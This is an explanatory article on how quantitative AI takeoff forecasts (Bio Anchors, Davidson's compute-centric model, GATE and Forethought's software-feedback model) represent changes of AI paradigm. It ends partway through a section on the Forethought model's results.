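# How quantitative AI takeoff models represent changes of paradigm

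## Background: takeoff models, effective compute and paradigms

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being economically important to being far beyond human ability. The term can also mean the speed of this change. A takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer simulation, that forecasts this period. Researchers build these models mainly to study how the pace of progress changes once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Most of these models treat an advance in AI software as equivalent to more computing power, and it is an open question whether that convention assumes today's kind of AI.

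### What goes into a takeoff model and what comes out

A takeoff model takes money, researchers and computing power ("compute") as inputs and produces a path of AI capability over time. Modellers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Takeoff speed is then the number of years this share takes to rise from 20% to 100%.

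The simulation moves forward in small steps of time. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, a step goes roughly like this:

1. Investment buys chips, and some of it pays for research into better chips and better software.
2. Multiplying the usable stock of chips by the efficiency of the software gives effective compute, part of which goes into training new AI systems.
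3. A curve converts the effective compute used in training into the share of labour tasks that AI can do. Past a threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional slice of tasks, until none remain.
4. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into step 1.

In Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, so progress speeds up.

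### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 units of training compute, and its researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with only 25. The new method is four times as efficient, so the laboratory now has 400 units of effective compute, measured relative to the old method. If it also doubles its chips, it has 800. The total doesn't show how much of this eightfold rise came from the method and how much from the chips, and the split makes no difference to the capability that a takeoff model predicts.

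The factor of four is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this step more speculative than the rest of their paper. It applies an efficiency gain measured in image recognition to training runs that included game-playing systems.

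Their definition depends on how much compute it would have taken to scale up the 2012 designs, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the systems of 2018. That amount is defined only if the 2012 designs would eventually have matched those systems.

The number also depends on how performance is measured. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, any definition of effective compute has to fix a measure of performance first, so the same advance can have different multipliers on different measures. A piece in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* counts better training data as software progress, and suggests that data may account for most of the measured gains. One of its examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger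 model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of thirty times or more. But the larger model had to be trained first, and distillation does not by itself let a laboratory go beyond that model with the same compute.

### Scaling laws

Effective compute is useful to a forecaster because performance depends on compute in a fairly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes and recorded their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of an unseen text. Lower is better. With model size and data chosen well, the loss fell as a power of compute:

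$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11% whether the model was small or large to begin with. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. It cannot hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly, and later researchers usually subtract a floor, the irreducible loss, before they fit the curve.

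No one has derived these laws from first principles in a way that guarantees they will hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as empirical regularities that may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. The laws also predict technical scores rather than usefulness. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as they predicted, but OpenAI still discontinued it.

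The older laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and researchers have started to fit curves to that stage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve with a straight line, both drawn against the logarithm of compute, and finds that both fit the data very closely. For mathematics and average scores, their predictions stayed reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, a much shorter range than the several factors of ten over which takeoff models extrapolate. The predictions were less reliable for coding and planning.

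### The growth law for research

Scaling laws cover what happens when a given design gets more compute. A takeoff model also needs an equation for how fast research improves the software, and modellers commonly borrow one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

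For AI software, $A$ is software efficiency and $I$ is the research input at a given time, such as the number of researchers or the money spent on them. The left side is the growth rate of $A$. The constant $\theta$ only sets the overall scale, so the behaviour of the model depends on the two exponents:

- $\lambda$ represents the duplication of parallel effort. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda = 0.5$ it takes four times as many, because people who work at the same time repeat one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
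- $\beta$ represents ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. If $\beta = 0$, a research team of constant size produces steady exponential growth for ever.

This law is called semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the model, but if $\beta$ is above zero, the growth rate falls unless research input keeps rising. $A$ grows at a steady rate only if $A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$ stays constant, so $A$ must grow $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $I$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is $r$, the returns to research. With $r = 2$, software improves by about 20% a year when research input grows by 10% a year.

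The ratio matters even more when AI does the research. If hardware is fixed and the research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, $A$ can replace $I$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. This rate rises over time if $r$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1.

There is good evidence that $\beta$ is above zero in many fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Exact values are harder to establish. Erdil and colleagues warn that the data often cannot even rule out $\lambda = 0$, which would mean that research input made no difference.

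One objection to the law concerns changes of paradigm. Returns might fall within each line of technology, but research as a whole might never get harder if new lines keep opening, as electric power followed steam and the semiconductor came later. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) consider this objection in the earlier version of their study and find that it fails for the United States economy, where research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. This is strong evidence about a whole economy over many decades, but weak evidence about a single field in the years just after its basic design has changed.

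The basic law also describes smooth progress, without the sudden jumps that can occur in practice. Erdil and colleagues plotted the efficiency of the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and found that it rose unevenly, then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. To represent such a series, they use random processes with a separate jump component.

### What counts as a paradigm

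The modern use of the word "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used it to mean the theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Most research solves puzzles within a paradigm. Occasionally, failures accumulate that the paradigm cannot resolve, and a rival replaces it, as Copernican astronomy replaced Ptolemaic astronomy. Kuhn also held that rival paradigms are partly incommensurable, because their followers disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, which leaves no neutral standard for ranking the two. Machine-learning writers use the word much more loosely. It can mean deep learning as a whole or just a new stage of training, and it rarely implies incommensurability, since the old and new systems are usually evaluated on the same tests.

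For takeoff models, an intermediate definition is the most useful. A paradigm is the basic design that AI systems share at a given time, and a paradigm change is the replacement of that design by another. The present paradigm is large neural networks that learn from large amounts of data by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. By this definition, the reasoning models of recent years, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are an improvement within the present paradigm. The Stockfish developers came closer to a paradigm change, on a small scale, when they largely replaced hand-written rules for judging positions with a trained network but kept the old search procedure.

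### Three ways an advance can change the need for compute

How much an advance disturbs a takeoff model depends on how it changes the relation between compute and performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) formalize this change in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by defining the compute-equivalent gain as a function $f(C)$ such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old method with compute $C$.

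If $f$ has the same value at every scale and for every capability, the advance is a uniform multiplier. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing word order, is probably close to a uniform multiplier within language modelling. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 44% gain in training efficiency from it in a small model, and found that language models improved with compute at nearly the same rate with and without a set of such refinements.

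The gain can also grow with compute. Suppose the loss above the floor is $aC^{-p}$ under the old method and $bC^{-q}$ under the new one, with $q$ larger than $p$. Setting the two equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If $q$ is twice $p$, the gain rises with the square root of the old method's compute, so a hundredfold increase in that compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the gain doesn't depend on $C$ and is a uniform multiplier. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a uniform multiplier shifts the line without changing its slope, while a scale-dependent gain changes the slope. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to Transformers, which underlie today's language models, seems to have changed the slope.

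Finally, an advance can bring a capability that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, because its performance levels off below that point. The function $f$ has no value there, and Gundlach and colleagues say informally that the old method would need "infinite" compute. The standard example is the single-layer perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s. It cannot learn to recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on, however long it trains, but a network with one more layer can.

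In practice, a forecaster can treat a very large efficiency gain, such as $10^{40}$, much like an undefined one, because nobody will ever have the compute to tell them apart. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the strength of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. For comparisons with brute-force search, the factor becomes astronomical and no longer means much. Hernandez and Brown conclude that new capabilities probably contribute more to progress than the measured efficiency gains, because researchers can measure efficiency gains only once some system has the capability.

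None of this corresponds exactly to changes of paradigm. Transformers changed the slope without being a new paradigm, and a new paradigm could in principle act as a uniform multiplier.

### The question

Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, that software progress only reduces that amount, and that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling approaches "within the current ML paradigm". *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and doesn't capture how its gains vary with scale.

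The equations themselves don't necessarily exclude a new paradigm. A defender of the approach can argue that the arithmetic is the same wherever a multiplier comes from, so a new paradigm worth a factor of 1,000 is entered as 1,000. This works if the old design would have reached the same abilities with 1,000 times the compute, and if the factor will still be 1,000 when training runs are a hundred times larger. Both conditions are empirical, and either could be false. Does putting all research into one multiplier therefore assume that the present paradigm continues?

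## Compute-centric models: from biological anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model grew out of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy usually known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors forecasts when a developer will be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that raises world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. It does not address takeoff, but it already contains much of what later models assume about paradigms.

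### How Cotra estimates the compute

The central quantity is the compute that would train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out how to use it. Nobody can measure this, so Cotra compares the task with biology. Most of the weight falls on estimates that treat the model as a neural network somewhat larger than a human brain:

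$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- $F$ is the number of operations the model performs in one second of running at human speed. Cotra puts the human brain at about $10^{15}$ and adds a factor of ten, because human designs are probably less efficient.
- $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, which gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$.
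- $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed for training. Cotra takes $K$ and $\alpha$ from trends in existing models, with $\alpha$ at about 0.8.
- $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in one data point. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, but months or years for learning to carry out long projects.

The horizon length is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Suppose training takes $10^{15}$ data points and $F$ is $10^{16}$. With a horizon length of one second per data point, the total is $10^{31}$ FLOP. With a horizon length of $10^{7}$ seconds, about four months, it is $10^{38}$. Cotra's median estimates for neural networks cover about the same range.

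Two of the other anchors skip the formula and count computation in nature directly. Cotra gives each hypothesis a weight and combines them:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, raised about a thousandfold | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The formula, with horizons of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and horizons of years | 10% |
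| Medium-horizon network | The formula, with horizons of hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The formula, with horizons of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons, about $10^{41}$ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than even the evolution anchor predicts | 10% |

Some of these estimates include amounts of compute that companies had already used. Cotra reasoned that if so little were enough, somebody would have built a transformative system by then. She therefore ruled out everything below $10^{23}$ FLOP, about the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and gave less weight to the range from there to $10^{27}$.

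The last row covers the possibility that the methods of 2020 could not produce transformative AI at any realistic scale. For example, gradient descent might always get stuck in poor solutions, even where a good one exists. Cotra thought 25% would be a defensible weight for this row but saw no good case for 50%, because trained networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less compute than evolution spent on those abilities.

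Cotra estimates when the affordable amount of compute, which rises over time, will meet the required amount, which falls as algorithms improve. The requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a cap on the total improvement. Cotra based this rate on the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition, which is a halving every 16 months. She slowed it down because researchers had optimised directly for that benchmark, which nobody can yet do for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) lists the other main assumptions, which are that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. These inputs give a 46% chance that the required compute is affordable by 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her overall median date for transformative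 AI from 2050 to 2040.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The median date moved to about 2090 when the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar ran the model with median forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs, which could make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been impossible or astronomically expensive. A halving time for the compute requirement can only describe steady progress. An infinite requirement stays infinite when halved, so a model of this form needs a separate probability for breakthroughs.

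### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson keeps the training requirement, stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, and makes two major changes. First, hardware and software follow the semi-endogenous growth law, so they improve faster when research spending rises, rather than at constant rates. Second, AI starts to do economic work, including AI research, well before it can do all economic work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, explains both changes.

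The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

$$E = S \times h \times M$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, $h$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $M$ is the number of dollars spent on the run. Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson fits the growth law to past data and finds that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 5 doublings of $h$ but only 1.25 doublings of $S$, so the returns to software research, $r$, are 1.25. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Every kind of algorithmic progress enters the model through $S$.

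The distance to cross is the effective FLOP gap: how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000, and anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs seems plausible to him. The evidence is weak and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, its predecessor. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives about 5 OOMs.
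- Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. If that relation held much further, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, so this suggests 2 OOMs.
- If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest need horizons of months, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- It is hard to hand over a fifth of a job without reorganising the rest. AI that can usefully do so may already be close to doing the whole job, which narrows the gap.

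All four arguments treat the step from 20% to 100% as a matter of scaling up the same kind of system. If the systems that do the first 20% could never do the last few tasks, however large they became, the gap would be undefined.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, $10^{32}$ effective FLOP trains AI that can do 20% of tasks, and $10^{36}$ trains AI that can do all of them. Suppose AI has automated a share $x$ of tasks. Human workers move to the remaining tasks, so the effort on each of these rises by a factor of $1/(1-x)$. If AI just keeps up on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does much more than keep up, output rises further, until the tasks that still need humans hold it back:

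$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{increase in output} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-x)^{1-1/\rho}}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is negative, and the more negative it is, the more strongly the scarce human tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess of $-0.5$ makes the exponent on the right equal to 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

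The same formula applies to research. If AI does half of the tasks in AI research, the yearly research input at least doubles, so the next round of automation comes sooner. Investment also grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks, which is Davidson's guess for when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. The main limit on software research is the supply of physical compute for experiments, which extra AI researchers cannot replace.

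### From eight years to three

Davidson starts with a toy calculation that leaves out all help from AI. At first, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because developers can give that run a rising share of the world's chips. When this share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Three years at the higher rate cover about 2 OOMs, and the other 2 take about five years. The average speed is 0.5 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts

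$$\frac{4 \text{ OOMs}}{0.5 \text{ OOMs per year}} = 8 \text{ years.}$$

The full simulation models human investment more carefully and includes some extra bottlenecks, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Automation multiplies the average speed by about 2.5, which shortens takeoff to about 5 years.

To represent uncertainty, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many of the larger gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs, which shortened takeoff to about 4 years. The draws also allow for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which lowers the median takeoff to 2.9 years.

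The training requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other parameter, including the gap. When Davidson lowered the requirement's median from $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years. But the requirement has a value only if 2020's methods would have worked at some scale.

### The assumption and the adjustment by eye

Davidson says near the start of the report that the model stays within the current paradigm. As in Bio Anchors, this includes new training methods that experts could find in two to five years of experimenting with the extra compute. But Davidson gives less weight than Cotra did to the possibility that this assumption fails, cutting the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The takeoff figures also leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, so they don't reflect cases in which present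 methods cannot get there this century.

Two further limits bear on paradigm changes. The equations make capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and they leave out data and training environments. Davidson therefore adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye:

| Percentile | Monte Carlo result (years) | After adjustment (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
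| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities that crosses even a wide gap quickly. He found the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing, and gave about a 6% probability to a jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to account for delays in deploying AI, reassigning workers and gathering data.

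The adjustment hardly moves the median but makes the spread much wider. Paradigm changes could contribute to the wider spread in either direction. A new paradigm might cause a sudden jump, but Davidson also lists the need for new paradigms among the bottlenecks that could slow takeoff. The adjustment does not separate paradigm changes from other causes, so readers cannot tell from it how much weight they received.

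Some people repeat the three-year figure without its condition. The blog Astral Codex Ten introduced it as a prediction that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of all human jobs to doing 100%, which replaces tasks with jobs and doesn't mention the paradigm. Davidson also weakened the link to the paradigm by arguing in the companion post that the main lessons hold even for readers who reject the compute-centric framework. Some of these lessons do hold, such as the point that smooth progress can still be very fast, but the three-year figure depends on the framework because it comes from a gap measured in effective compute.

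According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Epoch AI's *GATE* sets its training requirement the same way Bio Anchors does and, like Davidson's model, adds the effect of automating AI research. *GATE* therefore depends on the same condition, that some amount of compute would be enough with the methods available at its starting date.

### How the inputs have fared

AI has advanced faster than either forecast assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compares the forecasts' inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when Epoch AI finds about 200%. Effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold.

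Part of the reason is that Cotra relied on a measurement of progress in image recognition. By that time the task had become easy and left little room for improvement, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, which moved the date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved it to 2034. The rest of the change came from a much lower training requirement, which Crox inferred from an estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. That estimate is hard to check, so the new date's agreement with current expert opinion supports the model less than it seems to.

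Growth of 10.7-fold a year is slightly more than 1 OOM, so the 4-OOM gap in the toy calculation would close in about four years instead of eight, even without any help from AI. This holds only while spending keeps growing at its recent pace, which it cannot do indefinitely.

Most of the error came from one input, and correcting it did not require new equations, which is evidence in the framework's favor. But that input has to account for every new idea in AI research, and a good fit over a few years does not show what kind of ideas it captured.

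### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first has a trend that anyone can extrapolate, and biology can't supply the other two because the first human-level AI will use compute very differently from a brain or evolution. Similarly, knowing that a human brain runs on about 20 watts doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

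Yudkowsky argues that algorithmic progress does not fix this, because researchers will look for a different method instead of reducing the compute needed for the one Cotra imagines. He tests the assumed rate of progress on past systems. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, then methods from before the Transformer should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He finds this hard to believe.

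It is a good test, but it is persuasive partly because Cotra chose a slow rate. If efficiency triples every year, the same arithmetic gives a factor of 9 for GPT-2 and about 59,000 for AlphaGo. These factors are easier to accept, although the tripling rate comes from recent AI systems and may not apply to Go programs of that period. But no rate would be fast enough if the methods of 2006 would never have reached professional strength at any scale.

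The main reply comes from Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that Cotra estimates the cost of one expensive route to transformative AI. If researchers find a cheaper paradigm, transformative AI will arrive earlier, so the estimate still works as a rough upper bound on the date. Cotra had similarly argued that by the time the expensive route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Answering Yudkowsky directly, Karnofsky added that deep learning had already led the field for almost a decade, so its replacement by 2040 was far from certain.

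Yudkowsky answers that the bound holds only if the compute-heavy route works at all. He suspected that GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Progress since then counts against this, although recent systems also rely on training methods that GPT-3 did not have.

Karnofsky's defence works for dates but not for takeoff speed. A paradigm that needs less compute can only bring the date of human-level AI forward, but its effect on the length of takeoff depends on when it appears. If it arrives after AI can do 20% of tasks, it may shorten the remaining period to months. If present methods stall at 60% and the field has to wait for a new paradigm, takeoff may last for decades, even though the early stages went as the model predicted. The model's estimate of three years is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the length of takeoff.

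Astral Codex Ten concluded that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened by early 2026. The nearest candidate was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which the blog judged too small a change to count. The blog did credit Yudkowsky's argument that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

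Yudkowsky had also allowed that AI might still use familiar methods if it came as early as 2025. He objected mainly to forecasts that reach decades ahead, since three decades leave time for several big shifts in a heavily researched field. The corrected forecasts reach only a few years ahead, which makes the assumption of a stable paradigm easier to defend. However, the same models predict that AI will soon do research much faster than people can. If AI does decades' worth of research in those few years, there may still be time for the paradigm to change.

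## Software-feedback models: AI that improves its own software

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model covers money, chips and software together. A narrower group of models starts when AI can do all AI research, holds the stock of chips fixed, and is used to calculate how much further AI would progress through better software alone. Researchers expect the fastest feedback from software because a laboratory can use better software almost at once, while chip factories take years to build. Nearly everything in these models depends on how good the software is and how hard it is to improve.

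### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare two opposing effects of each software improvement. It gives a laboratory more and better automated researchers, but it also makes further improvements harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

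The balance depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If $r$ is 2, software doubles twice by the time cumulative input has doubled, and the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling of input requires twice as much new research, but at four times the speed it takes half as long. If $r$ is 0.5, research speeds up by only about 40% with each doubling of input, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

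To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which puts $r$ above 1. However, a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new system may take months. They think both obstacles will slow progress without necessarily stopping the acceleration, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs and shorten training runs.

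Later estimates are still very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Together, their 90% intervals span about 0.4 to 3.2, and only one of the three lies entirely above 1. The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when compute grew quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer advances that depend on scale, such as the Transformer.

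### The Forethought model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns $r$ into a forecast. Forethought is the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's report. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Without the constants that only set units, the equations are

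$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = S$$

- $S$ is the level of software.
- $L$ is the cognitive labour that goes into research. AI supplies all of it, so it rises in proportion to $S$.
- $C$ is the compute for experiments, which stays constant.
- $\alpha$ is the weight of labour relative to compute.
- $\lambda$ and $\beta$ represent duplicated effort and ideas getting harder to find, as in the basic growth law.

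Putting $S$ in place of $L$ makes the growth rate of software proportional to $S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$. Each doubling of software therefore changes the doubling time $D$ by the same factor:

$$D_{n+1} = D_n \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad p = \lambda\alpha, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

This $r$ is smaller than the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in the basic law, because adding AI researchers does not add chips. Only $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but $p$ also affects how quickly.

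Forethought counts any improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The model therefore has to represent a new capability as an equivalent number of extra workers. That conversion is doubtful for large differences in ability because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

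The inputs cover wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The automated workforce has 30 times as many researchers as the human one, each thinking 30 times as fast, so it supplies 900 times as much labour. Progress speeds up far less because the new researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. In the equations, having more researchers multiplies progress by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and faster thinking multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply a speed-up of between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems will already have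 found some of the easier improvements.

The median for $r$ starts from a measurement in computer vision and passes through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | $r$ after it |
|---|---|
| Starting value: software doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining add to the gains | 4 |
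| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the starting value and then bring it back below where it began, so a modest change in any one of them could move $r$ across 1. The correction for hardware scale is the most relevant to paradigm changes. Past researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had worked at that scale before. Hernandez and Brown's measurement, which holds performance fixed, excludes such gains and gives a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. Forethought therefore multiplies $r$ by 9/16. A new paradigm might make easy improvements available again without larger hardware.

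### The median case without a ceiling

Software, measured in equivalent copies, has recently doubled about every 3 months. An initial speed-up of 8 cuts this to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. With the median $r$ and $p$, the exponent in the doubling-time rule is

$$0.3 \times \left(\frac{1}{1.2} - 1\right) = -0.05$$

and $2^{-0.05}$ is about 0.966. Each doubling is therefore about 3.4% shorter than the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives a geometric series:

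$$0.375 \times \left(1 + 0.966 + 0.966^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.375}{1 - 0.966} \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

An infinite number of doublings fits into 11 months. The path looks less strange early on, when the first 20 doublings take five and a half months and improve software about a millionfold. After 100 doublings, late in the eleventh month, software is $10^{30}$ times better than at the start and doubles every nine hours.

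This pace depends heavily on $p$. In a similar calculation, Chan and colleagues use averages that correspond to an $r$ of about 1.4 and a $p$ of 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Their doubling time starts at 4.5 months, with no initial speed-up, yet progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their calculation leaves out limits on compute, which partly explains the difference.

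### Why the model needs a ceiling

Software efficiency must have a limit, because no program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert. Forethought uses comparisons with human learning to estimate that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the software that first automates AI research. The model lowers $r$ by a fixed amount each time software efficiency doubles, with the amount chosen so that $r$ reaches zero at the limit.

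In the median case, $r$ starts at 1.2. If it falls linearly to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the ceiling is 60 doublings away, $r$ falls by 0.02 with each doubling, and the acceleration ends after 10 doublings. By then the doubling time has fallen from about 11 days to about 9. Halfway to the ceiling, it has risen to four weeks. Most of the extra speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in the workforce, and relatively little comes from the feedback loop.

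The straight line is a guess. Forethought says returns could fall much sooner, for instance if large improvements require experiments too big for the available chips, or could stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

### Results and omissions

Forethought drew random values from these ranges in a Monte Carlo analysis:

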